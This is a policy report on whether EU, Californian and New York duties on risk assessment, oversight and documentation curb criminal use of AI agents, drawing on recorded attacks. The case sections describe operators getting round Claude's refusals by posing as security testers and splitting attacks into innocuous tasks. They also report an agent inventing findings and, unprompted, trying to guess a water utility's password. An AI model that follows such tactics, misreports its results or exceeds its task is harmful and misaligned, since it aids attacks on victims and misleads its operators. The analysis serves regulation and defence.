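# Do Required Risk Assessments, Human Oversight and Documentation Prevent AI Misuse?

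## What the duties require, and of whom

Ex ante duties are legal obligations that a company must meet before any harm occurs, usually before it releases a product or first puts it to use. Three such duties recur in recent laws on artificial intelligence (AI): assessing a system's risks, arranging for people to oversee it, and documenting what it can do. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains all three. California and New York have since passed narrower laws that rely on assessment and documentation. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) traces much of the EU scheme to product safety legislation, where the typical danger is a machine that fails when its user wants it to work. In autonomous misuse, by contrast, a person directs an AI system to do harm, and the system carries out most of the steps itself.

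Risk assessment is supposed to prevent harm by making a company look for dangers before release, when it can still change the design, add safeguards or hold the product back. This works only if somebody thinks of the danger and managers give the finding weight when they decide whether to release. Human oversight has a person watch the running system to notice trouble and stop it, provided that this person understands what the system is doing, reacts fast enough and wants to stop it. Documentation passes what the developer learned from testing to somebody else with a reason and the power to act on it, such as a regulator who can order changes or a business deciding whether to buy. It can prevent harm only if that person or business acts.

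### AI agents and the ways they do harm

An AI agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps, with limited or occasional supervision. A chatbot answers questions, while an agent built on the same model can also open a browser, run a program, read the result and decide what to do next. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic asked its model Claude to run a small office vending machine at a profit. Claude found suppliers for drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and at one point proposed to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. An improved version did better in Anthropic's offices but then lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation 5.

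The metal cubes were an accident. Everyone involved meant well, but the agent did its job badly. The discounts were closer to hijacking, in which an outsider uses an honest user's agent for the outsider's own purposes, for instance by planting instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. The user is a victim and would stop the agent if they noticed. Loss of control means that a model acts against its developer's wishes, for example by evading monitoring or resisting shutdown. It can happen without anyone intending harm.

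Deliberate misuse differs from these because the user tells the agent to commit a crime, and the agent complies. Making an agent more reliable and obedient reduces accidents but may make misuse easier. The categories can overlap, since a criminal might hijack someone else's agent and use it to carry out an attack. They still need different safeguards, and evidence that a duty prevents accidents is weak evidence that it prevents crime.

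The EU AI Act sorts harms somewhat differently. Article 15 addresses hijacking by requiring certain systems to withstand unauthorised outsiders who try to alter their use or outputs. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The definition does not mention intent, so on its face it covers both careless and malicious users. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse of agents, while the accompanying voluntary code demands extensive preventive measures.

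### High-risk systems

The Act divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers, which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines. A provider develops or commissions an AI system or model and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool is a deployer, and the firm that sells the tool under its own brand is the provider.

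The duties depend first on whether the system is high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows two ways a system can fall into that category. The first covers products that already need a third-party safety check under EU law, and the safety components of such products. The product types include lifts, toys and medical devices. The second covers systems intended for use in areas listed in an annex to the Act, such as education and the administration of justice. A provider can claim an exemption from the second category if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Systems that profile individuals cannot be exempted.

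Both routes depend on a system's intended purpose, meaning the purpose the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. Breaking into computer networks is not a listed purpose, and a general coding agent does not become high-risk just because criminals use it that way.

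For systems inside the category, the duties fall on both roles:

- Article 9 obliges the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life, one that, in the wording of the European Commission's *Article 9*, extends to conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse.
- Article 11 obliges the provider to draw up technical documentation before release and to keep it up to date.
- Article 14 obliges the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.
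- Article 26 obliges the deployer to supply those people. They must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months where it controls them, and suspend use and alert the authorities on finding that even proper use may present a risk.

The provider keeps the technical documentation for ten years and gives it to the authorities on request, rather than submitting it routinely. Where the Act requires an outside assessment body, that body may examine the documentation earlier. Deployers receive the shorter instructions for use, which must describe the system's capabilities and limits and any foreseeable misuse that may create risks.

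None of the high-risk duties is enforceable in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments did not change Articles 9, 14 or 26. Reports that the Act is "in force" can mislead. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that entry into force often only starts a transition period in EU law, and that a regulator can enforce a rule once it becomes "applicable".

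A high-risk system already on the market when the new dates arrive is subject to the duties only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

The Omnibus also added a rule that has applied since 2 December 2026. It bans placing on the market a system that can foreseeably and reproducibly generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards against this. The ban directly requires protection against misuse, whether or not the system is classified as high-risk. Legislators wrote no equivalent ban for cyberattacks or fraud.

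### Systemic-risk models

The second track, which lawmakers added late in the negotiations, applies to general-purpose AI models. Such a model is the trained component underneath many different products and can perform a wide range of tasks. It becomes a systemic-risk model if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. Because the classification does not depend on a model's stated purpose, this track covers the models behind general agents, which the high-risk rules mostly do not cover.

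These duties apply to few companies. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the relevant code said they had assumed the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, most of them well behind the frontier, and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

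Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intrusion. Article 53 requires them to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers. Article 55 has no equivalent to the human oversight required by Article 14, so the duties on these providers are mainly assessment, safeguards and documentation.

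The Act says little about how to do any of this. The details are in the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025, whose safety and security chapter turns Article 55 into a procedure. A signatory first writes a Framework, a standing document that defines tiers of risk, the safeguards each tier calls for, and estimates of when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. Then, at least before each new model goes on the market, it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. Cyber offence is one of four risks that every signatory must assess, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025). The assessment concerns the model but should also take account of the software and computing resources that people can foreseeably combine with it.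 This is important for agents, because much of what an agent can do comes from its tools.

The provider reports the result to the AI Office in a confidential Model Report, where it must justify its decision that the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider sets its own standard for what is acceptable. CSET considers the requirement to fix the tiers beforehand a safeguard, because a company then cannot relax its tolerance just before a launch. But a company can still choose a lenient tier at the outset. The public sees little of this, because signatories only have to publish summaries under limited conditions.

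Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories to the code. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A company that doesn't sign is still bound by Article 55 and must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. CSET says signing brings a "presumption of conformity", but the Act reserves that presumption for formal European standards. Until those standards appear, it merely allows providers to rely on a code to demonstrate compliance.

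These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market at that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require risk mitigation and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) presents these as powers to use when "technical compliance dialogues", its regular talks with providers, prove insufficient. The Omnibus also gave the Office sole supervision, with some exceptions, of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. This would include an agent that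 a model developer sells under its own name.

### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, regulates developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

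SB 53 comes closer than the EU Act to naming autonomous misuse. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would amount to theft or extortion if a human did it. But the definition only covers harm on the scale of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An agent that extorts money from a dozen companies would probably fall far short of that.

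Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing amendments with the legislature that brought it close to California's law. From 1 January 2027, the announced start date, large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Neither state requires anyone to watch a model while customers use it. Members of the US Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI by 4 December 2026, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The Strongest AI Bills Yet* (2026).

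The table compares the main duties. The EU fines are maximums, and the higher of the two figures applies, except to smaller companies.

| Duty | Bearer | Trigger | Recipient of the document | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: risk management and technical documentation (Articles 9 and 11) | Provider of a high-risk system | Release or first use, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Authorities on request; deployers get instructions for use | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
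| EU: human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Provider designs for it, deployer assigns people | Release and use, from the same dates | No routine report; deployer keeps logs | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU: evaluation and mitigation of systemic risk (Article 55) | Provider of a systemic-risk model | Most advanced capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | AI Office, through the Model Report if the provider signed the Code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, for intentional or negligent breaches |
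| California: SB 53 | Large frontier developer | Model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Public; Office of Emergency Services for incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York: RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | Similar to California, from January 2027 | Public; state oversight office for incidents | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |

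## What made recorded cases of autonomous misuse possible

A risk assessment can warn of an attack only if someone could have foreseen the conditions that made it possible. The recorded cases show what criminals and spies needed to have an AI system carry out most of an attack. Much of the detail comes from AI companies, which see only their own customers' activity and choose which cases to publish. Most of the rest comes from security firms that sell protection against such attacks.

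### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a spying operation that ran largely on Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

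The operators entered a target, and their software divided the attack into small technical jobs and passed these to several instances of Claude, which worked mostly with freely available security-testing programs. Claude mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. It also recorded its progress in writing, so an operator could resume the campaign after a break or hand it to a colleague.

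The operators stepped in at a few points to approve the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the number, speed and pattern of requests, which peaked at several per second. This figure measures only labour, and the operators still chose the targets and could have stopped at each approval.

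Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators got round the training by posing as employees of real security firms who were testing a client's defences, and by splitting the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. The activity was eventually detected because it was so persistent. Anthropic then spent ten days tracing the operation, closing accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations.

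Outsiders have little evidence to check this account against, because Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could compare with their own records. The 80 to 90 percent figure is Anthropic's estimate from its own data. Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that did not work. This weakness counts against claims of fully autonomous attacks, because the operators had to check Claude's results.

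### Extortion and the Mexican government breach

A few weeks before it discovered the spying, Anthropic (2025) had reported a case of what it called "vibe hacking", in which a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and extort money from them. The Japan Times (2025) put the number of victims at 17 or more, across government, health care, emergency services and religious institutions, with ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency. According to the security company Tenable (2025), the criminal had reached all of them by the time Anthropic closed the accounts. Anthropic then built an automated screening tool to catch similar activity sooner. This is a borderline case of autonomous misuse because a person directed the operation throughout, with more involvement than in the spying case.

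The largest theft in these cases took place in Mexico between December 2025 and February 2026. Live Science, citing findings by the security company Gambit Security, reported that an attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into nine government agencies and take data including 195 million identity and tax records. Live Science attributes the attack to a small group, and Claims Journal (2026) attributes it to a single hacker.

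Gambit recovered many of the attacker's files and asked Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment, to examine an intrusion at a water utility serving the Monterrey area. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Claude planned the intrusion and wrote the attack programs, revising them as they failed or succeeded, while the GPT models processed the stolen material and wrote it up in Spanish. One of Claude's programs was 17,000 lines long. Dragos found nothing new in the techniques, but judged that the model had done days or weeks of programming in hours.

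The attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment and no real knowledge of it. While exploring the utility's office network, Claude found a server that connected to the systems controlling water and drainage. Without being prompted, it identified the server as important and its login page as a way in, then ran an automated attempt to guess the password. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker ever reached the control systems. Dragos warned against "fear and hype" about autonomous attacks on infrastructure and said it had not observed that level of capability in real attacks. Even so, the model had found a target that the attacker might well have missed.

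The two AI companies' safeguards performed unevenly. OpenAI said its tools had refused the hacker's attempts to break its rules, and it banned the accounts. But Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* quotes Gambit's chief strategy officer as saying that ChatGPT gave the operator thousands of reports on which internal systems to attack next. Both statements could be true if the models refused open requests for hacking help but agreed to analyse data. Anthropic also banned the accounts involved. The bans may not have ended the activity. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists servers that seem to belong to the same attacker and that received new security certificates in April and June 2026.

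### Stolen access and ready-made attack software

In September 2026 Anthropic published a much longer set of cases, covering December 2025 to August 2026. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) concludes that the method used in the 2025 spying campaign had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so readers can infer little from them about how common such attacks are.

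In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The activist ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the secret codes that let software use a model and bill the key's owner. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group also stole keys from their victims, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. AI agents did nearly all the work in another of their operations, which reached the data of roughly 200 customers of a software company. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations, and its AI agents kept searching for software flaws while the group's members were away.

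Each of these attackers still had to assemble some software to direct the agents. ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI agents to probe a network's defences, made that easier. It is meant to help organisations find their own weaknesses. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a digest of reporting by The Hacker News, ARTEX came out in July 2026 and attackers misused it within weeks. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but copies continued to spread. Between June and late November, 8,427 ARTEX control panels were counted on the internet, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some of these panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers.

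Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026) reports that the Commission took several applications offline after detecting an attack on 22 October that used a publicly available AI tool. The Commission declined to name the tool, but Martin's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026) cites a POLITICO report that the EU's cybersecurity service had identified it as ARTEX. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements for more than ten days. Investigators found no evidence of a data breach affecting the staff as a whole.

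On 3 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, although experts had not yet seen more exploitation of software flaws, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). In the NCSC's assessment, attackers were combining frameworks such as ARTEX with cheap, capable open models or with access from illegal resellers. The frameworks worked faster than people, searched exhaustively and cost little to run. They exploited no new weaknesses and made enough noise on a network for defenders to detect them easily, though the NCSC cautioned that future versions might be stealthier. Standard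 security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

On 5 December, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) issued its own warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for AI.) It describes ARTEX as one example of a broader shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks", with campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement. According to the FBI, such attacks quickly link several minor security mistakes until the attacker has administrative control. It therefore advised organisations to cut off compromised accounts and systems automatically and have staff review the decision afterwards. The FBI did not name the victims or say how many incidents there had been. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning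 over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that a second US agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

### The seven enabling conditions

Seven conditions recur in these cases: model capability, tool access, access by harmful users, safeguards that can be bypassed, ease of scaling, late detection and exposed targets. Some attacks lacked one or two of these conditions, and several of the conditions need to be defined more broadly than their names suggest.

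Model capability means that the model can carry out the technical steps of an attack and adjust when one fails. Claude did this in both the Mexican and Chinese cases, although it invented results in one and failed to enter the control systems in the other. Attackers did not need the most powerful models. The cyber cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, but not the stronger Fable or Mythos. Anthropic attributes this to its safeguards on those two models, but attackers may also have had less access to them or found the cheaper models good enough.

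Without tools, a model can only describe an attack. The spies in 2025 connected Claude to ordinary testing programs and put their own effort into making the parts work together. Tool access should therefore include the software that assigns tasks to agents and stores their findings. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the ability to coordinate agents, more than technical skill, now separated high-risk users from low-risk ones. ARTEX came with much of that coordination already built in.

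Some criminals opened their own accounts, but the French-speaking activist worked through the accounts of honest customers, and other attackers bought access from resellers or ran open models. Checking the identity of every new customer would not have stopped any of those last three routes. Stolen keys also hide the attacker, because the activity appears under the name of the key's rightful owner.

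Attackers got round safeguards by lying about their purpose and by dividing the work into harmless-looking parts. Both methods exploit the model's limited information about a request. A security tester and an attacker may request exactly the same network scan, but only the tester has the owner's permission. An attacker who runs an open model on private machines can remove its safeguards, so this condition has to cover missing safeguards as well as weak ones.

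Small groups could attack many organisations at once because each additional attack cost little. In the spying campaign, Claude worked on several targets in parallel and kept a separate record for each. Another criminal group described by Anthropic attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, adapting one successful approach to each. Stolen keys reduced attackers' costs further by charging their usage to somebody else. Working at this scale also let the attacker tolerate Claude's mistakes, since a method that usually fails can still be worthwhile when each attempt costs almost nothing.

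Late detection lets an attack already under way go further. The company running the model or the victim might notice an attack, but only the victim can if the attacker runs an open model on private machines. Anthropic closed the extortionist's accounts only after at least 17 organisations had been harmed, and the Mexican campaign lasted two and a half months. The NCSC found that current frameworks are noisy, which suggests that many victims could have caught the attacks. A group that Anthropic linked to Russian intelligence had already begun to make detection harder by having AI agents rebuild its malicious programs whenever security products recognised them.

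Finally, the targets had security weaknesses. In Mexico the hacker exploited at least 20 flaws, according to Security Boulevard. The British and American agencies both blame familiar failings such as forgotten credentials and badly configured systems. Anthropic's cases include exceptions. The French-speaking activist broke into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw, and the Chinese-speaking group found several new flaws in a security product. The difference is probably because the NCSC was describing common attacks and Anthropic unusual ones. Familiar weaknesses matter more for most organisations, but fixing them would not have stopped every attack.

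The list leaves out the human attackers, who chose the targets in all these cases even if the model made many of the later choices. A law on AI systems can do little about the attackers' motives, but a developer, a customer or a potential victim can change each of the seven conditions to some extent.

### Who could have known, and when

The table sorts the conditions by who could have discovered them before an attack. Deployers and potential victims share a column because in several cases they were the same organisations.

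| Condition | A developer, before release | Only the deployer or victim | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model capability | How well the model performs in trial attacks | How its own agents perform on its own systems | What the model can do with tools that do not yet exist |
| Tool access | The tools it supplies and those already public | The tools and data it connects to its own agents | Which attack software will appear later |
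| Access by harmful users | How it checks customers and spots stolen keys | Where it stores its keys, and what its normal use looks like | Who will attack, and whose keys they will steal |
| Safeguards that can be got round | Whether known deceptions work | Which protections it has added or switched off | Deceptions that no one has yet devised |
| Cheap scale | Its prices and limits on use | Its own spending limits and alerts | What resellers and rival models will charge |
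| Late detection | How quickly its monitoring catches a simulated attack | Whether its staff would notice an intruder | How long a particular attacker will stay hidden |
| Exposed targets | That many organisations have old, unrepaired weaknesses | Its own weak passwords and faulty settings | Flaws that no one has yet found |

The developer's column has the most entries. Before releasing a coding agent, a company can connect it to public testing programs, have a tester pose as a security professional and divide an attack into small requests, and see how much the agent completes. It can also measure how long its own monitoring takes to raise an alarm. It can do all of this without guessing about a particular criminal. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that it had expected the relevant capabilities to keep developing, but that the speed of the change at scale stood out.

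Developers know much less about their customers' systems. When ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key to run attacks, the victim was best placed to know that it had left the key exposed and that the sudden activity was not its own. The developer could see unusual requests but would have had to tell them apart from a legitimate customer's new project. Knowledge of exposed targets is even more scattered. The water utility could have known about the server that Claude singled out, while neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had any reason to know it existed. Many potential victims do not use AI, so a duty on deployers would not cover them.

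A careful developer assessing a model in early 2026 could have expected somebody to package an attack system like ARTEX for general use, even though ARTEX itself came out that July, too late to be used in testing. By November 2025, the spies had shown that a modest amount of coordinating software could turn a coding agent and some public tools into such a system.

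## Would the required risk assessment list these conditions?

A careful developer could find most of the seven conditions before release, but the law may not require it to look for them. In the EU, this depends on whether the product falls under Article 9 of the AI Act or the Code of Practice, because the two treat deliberate misuse very differently.

### The steps of Article 9

In the text published by the European Commission, the risk management process that Article 9 requires has four steps:

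1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge from that use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate any other risks that appear in data gathered after release.
4. Adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures against the risks identified in step 1.

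Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants. In step 1, it might find that the program scores women lower than equally qualified men. In step 2, it might consider that a hurried recruiter could reject everyone below a certain score without reading their applications. In step 3, complaints after release might show that the program misreads foreign qualifications. In step 4, the company would retrain the program or redesign its screens, and then repeat the steps.

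The provider should remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, it should add controls for risks it cannot eliminate. It should also give deployers information and sometimes training. The provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable, but Article 9 does not define "acceptable".

The Article covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A theft of tax records like the one in Mexico would count, because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. An attack that cut off a town's water would also count. A ransom that a company quietly pays fits these categories less clearly.

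The provider defines the intended purpose, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) point out that misuse always falls outside that purpose. Breaking into a stranger's network is therefore misuse of nearly every product, and Article 9 covers it only if it is reasonably foreseeable.

The Act does not settle whether crime can be foreseeable in this sense. Its plain wording supports including crime, since people predictably use powerful tools to commit crimes, and AI companies and governments have published many examples. A provider might answer that the phrase comes from product safety law, where typical misuse is careless, such as taking the guard off a saw to work faster. Gardhouse and colleagues think the duties on high-risk systems may address misuse in principle but are framed around traditional product and security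 risks.

### Evaluating misuse without having to reduce it

A provider may not have to act against criminal use of its product even if it considers that use foreseeable. Article 9(2)(d), the fourth step, requires measures only against the risks identified under intended use. Read literally, it would let a provider record that criminals will probably use its product to attack hospitals and do nothing to prevent it. It also would not require measures against risks that first appear in data gathered after release.

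Other parts of the Article point towards a broader duty. Paragraph 5 requires the provider to judge the system's overall remaining risk acceptable, and an overall judgement that left out misuse would be odd. It also requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risks "identified and evaluated" under all of paragraph 2, which includes misuse. Legislators also had little reason to require an evaluation of misuse if the results could never affect what providers do.

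A reluctant provider could respond that paragraph 5 governs only the choice of measures that Article 9(2)(d) already requires. The broader reading seems better, but the narrow one is defensible. No court has had to choose between them, because the duties do not yet apply.

The testing rules do little to close this gap. A provider must test a high-risk system before release, using metrics and thresholds appropriate to its intended purpose, so a hiring program could pass every test without anyone checking whether it can break into a network.

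Article 9(3) narrows the duty further by limiting the whole Article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information. Most attack risks would probably pass this test in part, since a provider can train an agent to refuse certain requests or limit the commands it runs. But a provider cannot fix a forgotten password at a water utility through the design of its product. The word "reasonably" also leaves room for argument. A provider could claim that it cannot reasonably reduce the risk from network scans because blocking them would make its product useless to honest security testers.

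Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that this limit makes Article 9 poorly suited to harms the provider did not anticipate from an agent's real-world interactions. They see more promise in the requirement to repeat the process throughout the system's life, because agents often fail only after people start using them.

### How the Code identifies risks

Commitment 2 of the Code of Practice requires signatories to identify their models' systemic risks, whatever a product's stated purpose, and then write scenarios showing how each risk could lead to harm. The text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute combines an open-ended search for risks with a fixed list.

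In the open search, the signatory lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. It must consider what it knows about its own and similar models, including serious incidents and near misses. It must also gather information that does not concern any particular model, for example from incident databases, forecasts and interviews with experts. A signatory assessing a new model in 2026 should therefore have considered the 2025 espionage campaign, even if the attackers used a competitor's model.

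The signatory then examines the nature and sources of each possible risk and decides whether it is systemic. The Code lists three essential characteristics of a systemic risk: it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale across the value chain. Gardhouse and colleagues note that lawyers are unsure whether a risk must meet every part of the Act's underlying definition.

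This filter could exclude some autonomous misuse. Criminals have used mid-range and open models to run attacks, so a provider might argue that the danger is not specific to the most advanced ones. But the Code also lists characteristics that make a risk more likely to count as systemic, and several fit these attacks. For instance, the harm can develop faster than safeguards can respond, and a few people can cause a disproportionate amount of it.

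The fixed list, in Appendix 1.4, prevents a signatory from filtering out the most widely recognised dangers. Every signatory must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The Code's definition of cyber offence covers enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" and making attacks much easier for malicious people to carry out. Its examples include automated discovery of software flaws and "attack scaling". Most of the recorded cases would fit this definition. Without the second part, it might exclude the Mexican breach, because Dragos found no new techniques there. Fraud that involves no break-in is less certain to be covered, since it would have to qualify as harmful manipulation or be identified in the open search.

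### Scenarios and sources of risk

Measure 2.2 of the Code requires "appropriate" scenarios for each risk but lets the signatory decide how many to write and how detailed to make them. A company could write a single cyber scenario in which a foreign intelligence service uses the company's model to find unknown flaws in a power grid's software. That danger is serious, but the scenario would not lead anyone to consider a lone activist using stolen API keys.

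The choice of scenarios affects the rest of the assessment. Measure 3.3 requires the signatory to build on its scenarios when it models the risk by tracing how harm could come about. In testing, the signatory must be at least as good at getting the most out of the AI model as the misusers in its scenarios. If the scenarios assume unskilled misusers, the tests could therefore be undemanding.

The Code profiles outside groups that might steal a model, but it gives no similar profile of customers who might misuse one. When a signatory plans its security, it must consider groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation.

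It does, however, offer a long list of places to look. Appendix 1.3 sets out potential sources of systemic risk, and many of them correspond closely to the enabling conditions. Among a model's capabilities, it includes offensive cyber skills, autonomous operation, long-term planning and the use of tools. It also covers the circumstances in which people use the model:

- access to tools and computing power
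- scalability, such as running many copies in parallel
- the strategy for releasing and distributing the model
- the level of human oversight
- vulnerability to attempts to remove the model's guardrails
- the balance between attack and defence, including the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors
- the vulnerability of the environment that the model might affect.

The Code describes these sources as "potential" and the list as non-exhaustive, and it does not require signatories to consider every source for each risk. Article 55 of the Act is firmer, requiring providers to assess systemic risks "including their sources". A signatory that ignored its own release strategy would therefore have trouble defending its assessment, although it could still decide how much attention to give that strategy.

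### A coding agent and the same agent sold for hiring

A company might sell an agent for writing and testing software that can read files, run commands and open web pages. It would have much the same tools as the agent the spies used in 2025. As a general coding agent, it would not normally be high-risk, so Article 9 would not apply to it.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, this outcome depends on how the company describes its product. If the company advertises the agent as suitable for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertisements showed the agent sorting job applications. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can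 interpret the Act authoritatively.

A seller can therefore stay outside Article 9 by describing its agent narrowly and consistently. Relying on the seller's description is sensible if the aim is to keep untested software out of hiring decisions, but it does nothing about cyberattacks, because the narrowly described agent can still run the same commands.

Suppose the company sells the same agent to employers for screening job applicants. Recruitment is a listed use, so this version is high-risk and falls under Article 9. The company would have to look for discrimination, errors and invasions of privacy, and consider how recruiters might misuse the agent. Since the agent can still run commands, a conscientious company would add the possibility that a customer directs it to attack a network.

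The obvious remedy would be to remove the command line, which a recruiter hardly needs. Doing so to comply with Article 9 would make the hiring version safer, but the general version would remain on sale unchanged, and attackers would have every reason to choose it instead.

Responsibility can also move to another company. If a recruitment firm adapts the general agent for hiring, the firm becomes the provider and takes on the duties of Article 9. The original company must then supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. But according to Gardhouse and colleagues, these obligations do not apply if the original company clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. The recruitment firm might then have to assess the agent with little help from the company that built it.

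Firms cannot easily avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a product into parts. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), the draft guidelines treat a decision-making system and the agents that supply its data as one system. A coding agent that extracts facts from CVs for a ranking program would therefore be part of a high-risk system.

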